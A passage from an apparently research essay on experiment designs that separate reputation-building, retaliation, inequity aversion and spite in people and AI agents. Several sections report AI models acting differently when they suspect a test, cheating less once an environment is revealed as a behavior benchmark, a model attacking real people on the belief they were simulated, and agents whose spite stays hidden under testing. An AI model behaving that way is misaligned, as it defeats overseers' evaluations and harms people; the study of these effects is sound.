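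The timing of rejections is better evidence that visibility mattered. With every unequal offer weighted equally, the rejection rate in the open sessions fell from 39.8 percent in the first four rounds to 29.1 percent in the last four, while in the covered sessions it fell only from 24.2 to 21.4 percent. By the last two rounds, the open and covered rates were almost the same. If responders had just enjoyed letting proposers know they were being punished, the open rate should have stayed high to the end. If they were building reputations, the gap should close as fewer rounds remain, and seeing it close is more convincing than either the gap or the decline alone.

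It is less clear whose reputation this was. No responder met a proposer again, and no proposer saw a responder's record, so a rejection could not bring the responder better offers. It could help the other responders. Proposers switched to the even split 44 percent of the time after a rejection and 11 percent of the time after an acceptance. Abbink and colleagues therefore describe toughness as a public good that responders supplied to their group. (Copies of one AI model might share a reputation in much the same way.)

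Hiding the responses also changed what proposers offered. They offered an even split about half the time when responses were hidden and 36 percent of the time when responses were visible, so the two groups of responders faced different series of offers. With AI agents, an experimenter can avoid this by using the same scripted offers in both conditions.

In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher varied whether proposers could see how a responder had treated earlier offers. Each responder played ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money in each condition, against a new proposer each time, and stated a threshold, the smallest offer he or she would accept. When the records were hidden first, the average threshold was about 3 units, and it rose to more than 4 as soon as proposers could see them. When the order was reversed, the threshold fell just as quickly. Of the 94 responders,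 82 percent set a higher threshold when they could build a reputation, and the rest hardly changed theirs.

This comparison is far stronger than one of twelve sessions because it is within each person. Most of the people who rejected low offers anonymously asked for more once reputation mattered, which shows that they were not confused about when it matters. But the threshold of 3 may still be partly strategic. Even without a record, a proposer learned that his offer had failed, and a responder might have wanted to teach him a lesson for the benefit of others, as in the open sessions in Jerusalem and Bonn.

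*Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) reports an apparent exception. Responders at the University of New South Wales again faced a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves, and the experiment varied the other split the proposer could have offered. One group of 50 believed they were playing anonymous strangers once. Another 96 responders played two rounds with one partner and two with another, and everyone in the session heard each pair's decisions before the partners changed.

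| What else the proposer could have offered (proposer/responder) | Rejected 8/2, anonymous and one-shot | Rejected 8/2, repeated and announced |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60 percent | 52 percent |
| 2/8 | 42 percent | 38 percent |
| 10/0 | 18 percent | 23 percent |
| Nothing else | 14 percent | 49 percent |

Only the last row shows a statistically reliable change. Güney and Newell conclude that reputation and future interaction matter only when responders have less reason to object to the proposer's intentions. The proposer had no choice in the last row, so the rise there can't be retaliation for one.

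I would be slow to treat this as evidence against a reputation effect, though.

Unlike the first group, the second group had an audience and met each partner twice. Responders rejected the unavoidable 8/2 split 74 percent of the time in round 1 and 62 percent in round 3, when the partner was new, but only 42 percent in round 2 and 17 percent in round 4. Each rate comes from 24 people. Responders seem to have been sending a message to a new partner they expected to meet again, which doesn't require a wider audience. A test comparing public and private acts therefore has to give the agent a new opponent every time, or it will confuse building a reputation with teaching the current opponent.

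The helping game in Engelmann and Fischbacher's *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* separates the two conditions most cleanly. Eighty people played 80 periods in which a donor could spend 6 points to give a recipient 15. Each person had a score that recorded how often they had helped on their last five chances. At any time, donors could see the scores of only half the players, so people with and without a visible reputation played in the same group at the same time. The two halves swapped after period 40. When the recipient's score was visible, donors helped 74 percent of the time if their own score was public and 37 percent if it was private. When the recipient's score was hidden, the rates were 69 and 32 percent.

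Refusing to help a stingy recipient is the closest thing to punishment in the helping game, although it saves the donor money. Donors with public scores adjusted their help less closely to the recipient's record than donors with private scores did, since a refusal lowered their own score whatever the reason for it. Publicity can therefore reduce punishment as well as increase it. To predict the direction of the effect, an experimenter needs to know whether later opponents will reward looking tough, as they do for a defender in the entry game, or looking kind, as they do for a donor in the helping game.

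### Experiments with language models

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested how agents built from GPT-4o punish in public and in private. An agent watched a player keep all of a $10 endowment that the player could have shared. The agent could then pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Afterwards, a newcomer decided how much money to entrust to the agent. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the agent chose how much to send back. In the public condition, but not the private one, the newcomer knew whether the agent had punished. The agent knew in advance which condition applied.

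In public, 64.8 percent of the agents punished, compared with 48.9 percent in private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. The second inference goes too far, because an agent that punishes in private might dislike the gap between the selfish player and the one who got nothing, or might be following a rule, and this design can't separate those explanations.

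The result also depends on how Cross and colleagues built the agents. Without a persona (a short background and set of traits to act out), GPT-4o punished every time, so making the choice public could not increase punishment. Adding personas made punishment vary. A further prompt made each agent consider what kind of person its partner was and how that person might respond. Without this prompt, newcomers trusted punishers no more than anyone else, but with it they sent punishers 22 percent more. The public–private comparison used only agents with both additions, so it is unknown whether the 16-point effect also requires the further prompt. That prompt may well have contributed, since it directs an agent's attention to how others will react.

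The reputation also wasn't clearly profitable. If the newcomer's stake was also $10, a punisher received about 90 cents more than a non-punisher, or $2.70 after tripling, and punishing cost $2. But punishers also sent back a larger share, 55 percent against 45. On these averages, both kinds of agent kept about $6.75 of what they received, so punishers ended up $2 behind. An agent that planned to keep the extra money could have made a small profit. Punishers mostly didn't do this, which suggests that some of the public punishment was not a calculated investment.

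The other language-model experiment, *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), measures cooperation. Five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters played a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 1,000 test trials, the models were told that their choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents, and in the other half that it was anonymous and unrecorded. The public notice raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in the three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It raised cooperation by 3.9 points in the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, though at some levels of the opponent's reputation those models cooperated more when told the choice was anonymous.

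These are small models by current standards, and none of them could give up some of its own payoff to hurt another player. The wording of the public notice is a further problem, because it also announced that cooperating would add 1 to the model's reputation and defecting would subtract 1. The game's payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A model that added the reputation point to its payoff would get 4 from either choice against a cooperator. Against a defector, it would get 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Cooperation would then be at least as good whatever the opponent did, even if the model ignored future opponents. Jung, Oh and colleagues would have needed a public notice without the points to rule this out.

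### Whether the agent believes it is unseen

An agent that doubts the promise of privacy may behave in private as it does in public, which shrinks the measured difference between the conditions. Suppose half of the GPT-4o agents in the private condition acted as though the newcomer would find out. For the average to be 48.9 percent, the other half would have had to punish only 33 percent of the time, and the true effect of publicity would be 32 points instead of 16.

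Experimenters can ask human subjects whether they believed a game was one-shot and anonymous. Fehr and Henrich report a questionnaire given to 120 subjects after anonymous one-shot games about contributing to a common pot. Ninety-six percent said they had believed that they would meet new people each round and that their identities would stay hidden. Fehr and Henrich attribute this to careful instructions and a laboratory that never lies to its subjects. People might still respond to an audience they don't consciously believe in. Güney and Newell cite an experiment in which a picture of eyes on the computer screen made people more generous in dividing money.

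Language models have more reason for doubt, because developers do record and read what they write in tests. Anthropic looked for signs that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 believed it was being tested, and published the results in the system card, the report a developer releases with a new model. cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behavior, and a public–private experiment would need both.

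An agent's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning or a restriction. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially raised its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and lowered it when the purpose was wrong. All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so one can't assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

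peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems at first to contradict this. Adding one line, that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior, cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the added line did more than announce a test, since it gave away that the test was about behavior. On that reading the two findings agree. They are bad news for a prompt that tells an agent its choice is "anonymous and will not be recorded", because few sentences hint more strongly that the experimenter is interested in what the agent does unobserved.

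Developers are also an audience, because they can retrain, restrict or release a model. A model might therefore give up payoff in a game so that they treat it better later, which would be reputation-building aimed at someone outside the game. A milder version of this problem arises with human subjects. Engelmann and Fischbacher note that players with private scores may have helped in order to look good to the experimenter, and they cite earlier work in which people gave much less once the experimenter couldn't trace their choices.

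If the agent knows that developers can read everything in both conditions, their influence may largely cancel out when we subtract the private punishment rate from the public one. But it still affects the private rate itself. A model that punishes when no future opponent can see may be spiteful or inequity-averse, or it may be doing what it thinks its developers would approve of. The private rate is therefore weaker evidence about motives such as spite and inequity aversion in a language model than in a student whose choices nobody can trace.

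### Separating an audience from its consequences

The word "public" could change behavior by itself. Language models have learned from many texts in which people behave better when watched, and the word might prompt a model to do the same even if no one can reward it. In the GPT-4o experiment, this would look exactly like reputation-building, since punishing a selfish player is both respectable and, in principle, useful. The entry game is more informative because a defender that wants to look nice would presumably fight less in front of others, while one building a reputation for toughness would fight more.

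A third condition can test this directly. Onlookers see the fight, but the agent is told truthfully that they will never play against it or pass on what they saw. The table shows what each kind of defender would do when many entrants are still to come.

| Who learns of the fight | Reputation-builder | Defender that wants to look tough to anyone | Strongly spiteful defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the entrant | Accommodates | Accommodates | Fights |
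| Onlookers who will never play | Accommodates | Fights | Fights |
| Later entrants | Fights | Fights | Fights |

The middle row also picks out the people Tingley and Walter had in mind, who enjoy being known as strong and would go on fighting for spectators. (The defender in the third column cares about onlookers and not about the entrant's own opinion. If it cared about that too, it would fight in all three rows, and the test would mistake it for a spiteful one.)

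An experimenter can also make acts visible or hidden through the game's design, without announcing it. Abbink and colleagues put a question mark on the proposer's screen, and Engelmann and Fischbacher displayed a score or left it out. For a language model, the experimenter could first have the agent play a few rounds as an entrant. In one version, its screen would list what the defender did to earlier entrants. In the other, the same space would list something irrelevant, such as the earlier entrants' identification numbers. When the agent then becomes the defender, it knows what entrants can see without having been given the words "public", "private" or "anonymous". The experimenter could also keep the record visible but let a coin toss decide whether the next entrant comes in. Entrants would still see the fight, but it could no longer deter them, so a reputation-builder that understands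 the coin toss should stop fighting.

Whatever the method, the experimenter should check what the agent believes. Part of this is easy with a language model, because a fresh copy can read the same prompt and answer questions without affecting the copy that plays. The experimenter can ask the fresh copy how likely the next entrant is to learn of the fight, and separately how likely a developer is to learn of it. It also helps to promise the agent only what is true, which may be that no later entrant will see the choice rather than that nobody will.

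The answers are still only partial evidence, because a model can apparently give one answer about who is affected and act on another, or on none. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined an incident where the model attacked people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

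The experimenter can add a behavioral check, a positive control that instructs the same model to maximize its own total payoff across all the entrants in both the public and private conditions. If the model fights in public and accommodates in private, it can follow the difference between the conditions and act on it. If it fights just as often in private, either it doesn't believe the fight is hidden or it doesn't understand what hiding the fight implies. In that case, private fighting by the uninstructed model can't be attributed to spite or inequity aversion.

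## Varying who can recognize whom

An experimenter can keep a fight from affecting an agent's reputation by hiding either the fight or the identity of the defender that fought. In the second case, later entrants can read about every fight, but the reports don't say which defender was involved. The next entrant can't tell whether it faces a defender that has fought or one that has always given way, so a defender has little to gain by looking tough. This changes identifiability, meaning whether others can recognize a party from one encounter to the next.

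The simplest version makes everyone anonymous, so entrants can't recognize the defender and the defender can't recognize entrants. If the defender then fights less, it may be because it can no longer build a reputation, or because it can no longer identify an entrant it held a grudge against. This test can't separate the two explanations.

### Two directions of recognition

The remedy is to vary the two directions separately. Reputation-building works only if entrants can recognize the defender. Retaliation for something an entrant did in an earlier encounter works only if the defender can recognize the entrant. Inequity aversion and general spite need neither, since they depend on the payoffs, and the same goes for the rule "fight every entrant". (Retaliation for the entry that has just happened needs no recognition either, so this design can't detect it.)

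In the entry game, this means letting entrants come back. A defender might resent repeated entry, gaining satisfaction worth 0.2 for each unit an entrant loses in a fight, multiplied by the number of times that entrant has entered its market, including the present one. A fight lowers the entrant's material payoff by 6 and the defender's by 2. The satisfaction is worth 1.2 at a first entry and 2.4 at a second, so this defender accommodates the first and fights the second. If it can't recognize entrants, and half of them are entering for the second time, it expects satisfaction worth only 1.8 from a fight and accommodates everyone.

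The table shows what each kind of defender does when many encounters remain.

| Defender recognizes entrants | Entrants recognize defender | Selfish reputation-builder | Retaliator | Strongly spiteful or inequity-averse defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accommodates | Accommodates | Fights all |
| No | Yes | Fights all | Accommodates | Fights all |
| Yes | No | Accommodates | Fights returning entrants | Fights all |
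| Yes | Yes | Fights all | Fights returning entrants | Fights all |

Full anonymity changes the condition from the last row to the first, and both the reputation-builder and the retaliator stop fighting. In each middle row, one of them fights and the other never does.

In the third row, entrants meet 20 defenders at random and can't tell them apart. Red has entered this defender's market before and is now entering again, while Blue is entering for the first time. A selfish defender would lose 2 by fighting Red. Even if the fight scared Red out of its next market, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the market would be this defender's, so the expected gain is 3/20, or 0.15. Red would have to stay out of 14 markets before the expected gain exceeded the loss. The selfish defender therefore accommodates both entrants, the retaliator fights only Red, and a spiteful defender with σ = 0.4 fights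 both. This cell needs a large pool of defenders because with only two, the expected gain would be 1.5 per market and would exceed the loss after two markets.

A defender might also single out Red to build a reputation for never forgetting. This requires recognition in both directions, so the defender would single out Red in the last row but not in the third, whereas a retaliator would do so in both. A defender following the rule "fight anyone who has come in before" would still look like a retaliator, but the coin toss from the first section can separate these two if it decides Red's first entry.

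### Fixed partners and changing strangers

The best-known human precedent compares people who stay in one group with people who keep changing groups. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students at the University of Zurich play in groups of four. In each of ten periods, players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. One point cost the punisher one token, while ten points cost 30.

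"Partners" stayed in the same group throughout. "Strangers" were in sessions of 24, and the computer drew new groups every period.

| | Partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra punishment points for each token below the others' average | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Punished players who contributed more in the next period | 89 percent | 78 percent |
| Average contribution, all periods | 17.0 tokens | 11.5 tokens |
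| Average contribution, final period | 18.2 tokens | 12.3 tokens |

A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two thirds of that period's earnings. Punishment rose more steeply with the shortfall among partners, but strangers punished more often. Roughly half of all individual contributions by strangers were below the maximum and drew punishment, compared with roughly a third among partners, because strangers gave less and so provoked more punishment. An experimenter who only counted punishments would conclude that a lasting relationship makes people less punitive.

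Strangers also punished when they had no prospect of meeting again. In a longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) describe two further sessions in which each player met every other player exactly once and knew it. Players punished low contributors as heavily as in the ordinary stranger sessions, and some still punished them in the last period. However, people may treat a single encounter as part of a longer relationship and punish in the mistaken hope of future gain. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* compares this explanation with a plain preference for punishing and argues that its experiments help distinguish the two. It also rejects simple forms of the theory that people punish strangers for the benefit of whoever meets those strangers next.

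Reputation is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.42 and 0.24, because the partners had almost no chance to build one. Fehr and Gächter shuffled the order in which the other three players' contributions appeared on the screen each period, so a player couldn't link this period's free-rider to last period's. Players also never learned who had punished them. Individual partners were therefore as anonymous as strangers, and both treatments belong in the first row of the table above.

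Partners and strangers did differ in several other ways. A partner could profit if the player they punished contributed more afterwards. Punished partners who had contributed less than the full 20 tokens raised their contributions by 4.6 tokens on average, which was worth 1.84 tokens a period to each of the others. Two punishment points cost 2 tokens, so if the punishment caused the increase, the punisher could recover that cost within two periods. Partners also had a common history and soon agreed on what each should give. Among partners, 57 percent of contributions were within 2 tokens of the others' average, compared with 26 percent among strangers, so the same shortfall was a clearer breach of a norm. Finally, a partner who wanted revenge at least knew that whoever had punished them was still in the group. Some players said afterwards that they had punished high contributors on the guess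 that these had punished them earlier.

The final period shows how much history matters. Neither treatment had any future left, yet partners contributed about 6 tokens more than strangers.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) has the same confound in an experiment on AI agents. Small open models play 100 rounds against either one fixed opponent or changing opponents. In the changing condition, the prompt includes a notice that opponents will change and omits the history with any particular opponent. A difference in behavior between the two conditions could come from the lack of a shared future or from the missing history.

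Kamei and Putterman, in *Play it Again*, came closer to isolating recognition. Their players kept an identification number for a series of ten periods and could express preferences about whom to play with, then started a new series without their old reputations. Depending on the treatment, they could see a prospective partner's average contribution over all earlier periods of the series, over a random half of them, or not at all. Cooperation was higher, and tended to grow from one series to the next, when the reports were informative and cooperation was lucrative. Even without reports, some players formed lasting partnerships because they could recognize earlier partners by their numbers. The experiment measured contributions, but the same numbering could easily be used to fill the four cells of the entry game. The experimenter would give every defender and entrant a number and, each round,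 reshuffle the defenders' numbers, the entrants' numbers, both or neither.

Making an agent recognizable can also expose it to revenge. Nikos Nikiforakis repeated the partner and stranger treatments but let punished players punish in return. Contributions then fell steadily toward zero in both treatments, about as fast as with no punishment. An agent that expects such revenge may punish less when others can recognize it, even if it wants to look tough. This problem is small in the entry game, where entrants can hurt a defender only by entering.

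### People and learning agents in Clean Up

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested people and reinforcement-learning agents under the same change in identifiability. Both played Clean Up, a simple five-player video game in which players earn points by collecting apples in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river some distance away, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, until they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but not while collecting apples, so each would rather someone else did the cleaning.

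The 120 human players were recruited through University College London and played in 24 groups. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in each condition, and half the groups started with the anonymous condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different color, and a row of bars showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, each player saw the other four in the same color and saw only their own bar.

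The agents learned the game from scratch by trial and error, 120 of them in each condition, each with its own neural network. Hughes and colleagues added a term for reputation to their reward:

r = r_e − α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here r_e is the reward from the game itself, mostly for apples, c is the agent's own recent cleaning, and c̄ is the group's average. The formula has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's but compares cleaning instead of payoffs. Hughes and colleagues drew α from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20, so the penalty for falling behind the group was about 15 times the penalty for getting ahead of it by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, they added heavy noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned.

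Both people and agents cleaned more when they were identifiable. Human groups spent 396 steps per episode cleaning when identifiable and 337 when anonymous, a difference of 18 percent. Groups of agents spent 422 and 299 steps, a difference of 41 percent. Earnings were also higher when participants were identifiable, at 1,227 points against 982 for people and 604 against 339 for agents. The human episodes were longer and the apples grew under different settings, so the human and agent levels aren't comparable. People also said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 when anonymous.

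These results concern contribution, not punishment. Players could use a "ticketing" tool to give up 4 points and take 40 from someone else, but Hughes and colleagues kept it the same across conditions and did not study it. It may still have affected the cleaning, because a shirker with his own color is easier to single out for a ticket. The colors and the bars also changed together, so the extra cleaning could come from recognizing individuals or just from knowing how much the group was doing. Players also lost the ability to recognize others and to be recognized at the same time, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

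The agents' results are even weaker evidence about reputation-building as defined here. The reward formula penalized agents directly for cleaning less than the others, so they had a reason to clean even if they didn't expect better treatment from anyone. Adding noise made the penalty track each agent's own cleaning less closely, which may be enough to explain why they learned to clean less. Hughes and colleagues also trained separate agents for each condition, so the comparison shows only what agents learn with and without identities. Testing whether a trained agent's cleaning still depends on being recognized would require taking agents from the identifiable condition and making them anonymous.

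Hughes and colleagues don't claim that reputation must explain the human behavior. But they argue that anonymity shouldn't affect earlier Clean Up agents, including ones averse to unequal rewards, because those agents' motives don't depend on who is who. This matches the two-by-two design's prediction for inequity aversion. Running those agents in both conditions would be a useful negative control, a case where the test should find no effect.

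### Copies that share a model

Anonymity is harder to achieve with AI agents, because many of them can be copies of one model. An entrant that can't tell one copy from another may still know which model it faces and what other copies have done. In Affonso's cooperation games, an opponent who knew only the model's name could have predicted nearly every first move by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano. A copy that can't be individually identified can therefore still build a reputation for its model or developer, much as the responders in the covered-response game built one for their group.

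Suppose the 20 defenders in the third row are copies of one model, and each fight keeps one entrant out of some copy's market later on. A copy that counts only its own payoff would give up 2 by fighting and gain an expected 0.15, so it accommodates. A copy that counts the payoffs of all 20 gives up 2 for a gain of 3, so it fights. A copy that counts only its own payoff might also fight if it reasons that the others, being identical, will decide as it does. If all 20 fight, each gives up 2 and gains an expected 20 × 0.15 = 3. An experimenter might mistake this fighting for spite because the copies are anonymous as individuals.

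The experimenter can test for concern about a shared reputation by varying what entrants see: nothing about the defender, only its model's name, or the name and an individual number. The agent has to know which condition it is in. If it fights more when entrants see only the model's name than when they see nothing, it is acting to protect a shared reputation. A spiteful agent would fight equally in all three conditions. An agent might also fight less when entrants see its model's name, perhaps to make its developer look good. That would also show concern for a shared reputation, though not one for toughness. Moves should be limited to choices such as "enter" or "fight", since entrants might recognize a model by its prose.

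No experiment described here makes this comparison. The nearest one changes what the agent is told about its opponent. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four models played a 20-round game, with 10 points to keep or contribute to a common pot in each round. The prompt either called the opponent "another AI agent" or gave the model's own name, as in "You will play a game with GPT-4o." In the first two of three studies, the name was false and the opponent was a different model.

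Telling a model that it was playing against itself changed its contributions by up to about 4 points, but the direction depended on the other instructions. When both players had instructions to favor the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less on average if told it faced itself. When both had instructions to favor themselves, it contributed 3.0 points more. With neutral instructions for both players, none of the four models changed its contributions by more than about half a point. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning, and the largest average change fell to 1.3 points. In the third study, which used four real copies in each game, Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to favor the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it faced itself, whereas in the earlier studies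 the same information had made it contribute less.

Players could not punish each other in these games, and the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, so the reason for the changes is unclear. The effect also depends on a model knowing its own name, which the quoted prompt did not supply. Still, the results suggest caution about revealing names in the entry game. If the defender and the entrants run on the same model and the experimenter reveals everyone's name at once, the defender learns both that the entrants know which model it is and that it is playing against copies of itself. To test for a shared reputation, the experimenter should reveal the defender's model to the entrants without changing what the defender knows about their identities.

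## Telling inequity aversion from spite by changing the payoffs

Suppose a defender meets one entrant, once, and both know that nobody will ever learn what happened or who took part. A fight can't improve anyone's later behavior, so a selfish defender accommodates. If a defender fights anyway, the reason could be inequity aversion or spite. Neither depends on the audience, the horizon or the names, so changing those won't tell the two apart. But inequity aversion depends on the payoff gap and spite depends on the entrant's loss, and an experimenter can change the gap without changing the loss, or the loss without changing the gap.

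### Three versions of the entry game

Each pair of numbers gives the defender's payoff first and the entrant's second.

| Version | Entrant stays out | Defender accommodates | Defender fights | Inequity aversion leads to a fight if | Spite leads to a fight if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5, 3 | 2, 6 | 0, 0 | α > 0.5 | σ > 1/3 |
| Poorer entrant | 5, −1 | 2, 2 | 0, −4 | never | σ > 1/3 |
| Equal loss | 5, 5 | 2, 6 | 0, 4 | never | σ > 1 |

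The base row repeats the game and the thresholds from the first section.

The poorer-entrant version takes 4 points from the entrant in every outcome, so the entrant's decision doesn't change. A fight still lowers the defender's payoff by 2 and the entrant's by 6, so the threshold for spite stays at one third. But accommodation now leaves both sides with 2, and a fight puts the defender 4 ahead. An inequity-averse defender that fought would give up 2 points to create a gap where there was none, and no values of α and β make that worthwhile.

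Negative payoffs could distort the results, since an agent may treat losses differently from gains. The experimenter can avoid them by instead giving the defender 4 extra points in every outcome. The payoffs become (9, 3), (6, 6) and (4, 0), with the same gaps and thresholds.

In the equal-loss version, a fight takes 2 points from each side, so the entrant is 4 points ahead whether or not the defender fights. Inequity aversion therefore gives the defender no reason to fight. Spite gives it a reason only if it values a point lost by the entrant more than a point of its own, so a defender that cares only about the difference between the two payoffs gains nothing by fighting. The payoff for staying out has to rise from 3 to 5, because the entrant gets 4 from a fight and would otherwise enter even if it were certain of one. With 5, the entrant again breaks even when the chance of a fight is one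 half.

In the equal-loss version, a fight must take the same number of points from both sides to leave the gap unchanged. The defender therefore loses one point for each point it takes from the entrant, whereas in the base version it loses one for every three. If a defender stops fighting, the reason could be the unchanged gap or the worse ratio. The poorer-entrant version keeps the base version's ratio, so it better distinguishes inequity aversion from spite. The equal-loss version is more useful for finding defenders that fight almost regardless of the ratio, because of a rule or a strong urge to retaliate.

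Testing only one size of loss from fighting can also miss a mild motive. Suppose a defender has α = 0.3, σ = 0.2 and no dislike of being ahead. In the base version, accommodating is worth 2 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the defender fights, although neither motive alone would have been enough. In the poorer-entrant version it accommodates, which might suggest that it isn't spiteful. If the experimenter reduces the loss from fighting to 1 point, the threshold for σ drops from one third to one sixth, and the same defender fights. Running the poorer-entrant version with several sizes of loss therefore shows roughly how large σ is, not just whether it exceeds one third.

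### Changing what the entrant did

Retaliation looks like spite in all three versions. If the defender gets satisfaction worth r for each point lost by an entrant that chose to enter, r replaces σ in every threshold. To separate the two, the experimenter must keep the payoffs fixed and change what the entrant did.

One control is the coin toss from the first section. Inequity-averse and spiteful defenders still choose between (2, 6) and (0, 0), so they fight as before, but a retaliator accommodates. The difference could be large in people, since anonymous responders in Güney and Newell's study rejected an unequal split far less often when the proposer had no alternative.

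The other control gives the defender a chance to harm an entrant that has stayed out. The payoffs are (5, 3), and the defender then learns that it can give up 2 points to reduce the entrant's payoff by 6. A spiteful defender does this if σ exceeds one third, as in the base version. An inequity-averse defender has no reason to because it is already ahead, a retaliator hasn't been provoked, and the rule "fight every entrant" doesn't apply. The option has to come as a surprise, because an entrant that expected it would have less reason to stay out.

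| Situation | Inequity-averse (α = 0.6) | Spiteful (σ = 0.4) | Retaliator (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | Fights | Fights | Fights |
| Poorer entrant | Accommodates | Fights | Fights |
| Equal loss | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates |
| Base version, coin toss decides entry | Fights | Fights | Accommodates |
| Entrant stayed out | Does no harm | Harms it | Does no harm |

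Economists call a game of this last kind money burning. In a version from *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could spend up to 20 of their own tokens to destroy another person's bonus. Each token spent destroyed five, and people knew that nobody would gain from it. The targets had looked up an AI model's answer to a task, and the experiment was meant to test whether others thought their bonus undeserved. When the game is used as a control for spite, the target should have done nothing that anyone could hold against it.

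### What people do when punishment can't close the gap

Falk and colleagues compared cheap and expensive punishment in an experiment with 213 students in Zurich. Each student played an anonymous prisoner's dilemma once, in a group of three. Everyone earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected, and in a mixed group each defector earned 20 more than each cooperator. Students also decided how much they would spend to punish the other two in every possible case. In the cheap treatment, each token spent removed 2.5 from a defector or 3.33 from a cooperator. In the expensive treatment, it removed 1, as in the equal-loss version of the entry game.

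| Who punished whom | One token removes 2.5 or 3.33 | One token removes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punished defectors | 68.5 percent | 59.6 percent |
| Cooperators punished cooperators | 6.8 percent | 0 percent |
| Defectors punished defectors | 40.4 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Defectors punished cooperators | 34.0 percent | 0 percent |

Inequity aversion can't explain why 59.6 percent of the cooperators punished, because they stayed exactly as far behind however much they spent. General spite can't explain it either, since none of them punished a fellow cooperator. Falk and colleagues conclude that they were retaliating. The cooperators who punished removed almost the same amount in both treatments, an average of 8.3 tokens when punishment was cheap and 8.0 when it was expensive, even though the expensive punishment cost them about 2.5 times as much. They seem to have chosen the penalty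 they thought was fitting, regardless of its cost.

The defectors behaved differently. When punishment was cheap, a third of them paid to hurt cooperators who were already 20 tokens poorer and had harmed nobody. Spite seems the only plausible motive, unless the defectors expected the cooperators to punish them and were retaliating in advance. When it cost one token to remove one token, only one of the 46 defectors punished anyone. Falk and colleagues infer that defectors wanted to increase their lead. A σ between 0.4 and 1 predicts the same result, and choices between payoffs can't distinguish that much spite from a wish to be ahead.

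The experiment found at least two kinds of punisher. Of the 120 students in the cheap treatment, 50 were cooperators who punished defectors and 16 were defectors who punished cooperators. An average α or σ for the whole group would describe neither kind. The share of spiteful defectors is uncertain, though, because when another 102 students responded to their partners' actual choices, only 4 of the 23 defectors punished a cooperator. In both treatments, students chose whether to cooperate, and fewer did in the expensive one (51 percent, against 61 percent in the cheap one), so the two columns cover slightly different groups of people.

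Falk and colleagues also made cooperators cheaper to punish than defectors, to test another version of inequity aversion in which people compare themselves with the group's average instead of with each member. Someone who only wants to do better relative to the average would punish whoever is cheapest to punish, but cooperators paid the higher price to punish defectors. So in a game with several AI agents, an experimenter should record whom each agent punishes as well as how much it spends.

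### Forms of spite that training could produce

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies destructive conflict between advanced AI systems, has asked whether training could produce spiteful agents. Writing for the center, Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This includes wishing to harm anyone at all, those who have done wrong, or members of a particular group. The control with an entrant that stays out can detect a wish to harm anyone, and the coin toss can detect vengefulness. To test for spite toward a group, the experimenter could keep the entrant that stays out and vary its identity, for instance by using a copy of the same model, another developer's model or a person.

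Macé and colleagues suggest two routes to spite besides those in the first section (frightening others and outscoring them). An agent trained to imitate people may copy their habit of retaliating when it doesn't benefit them. Or an agent may learn something useful in training that turns into spite in new situations. In their example, agents learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment for any defection. Nobody defects, so the punishment never happens and training never makes it less harsh. Such an agent would look peaceful in any test where its opponents behave well.

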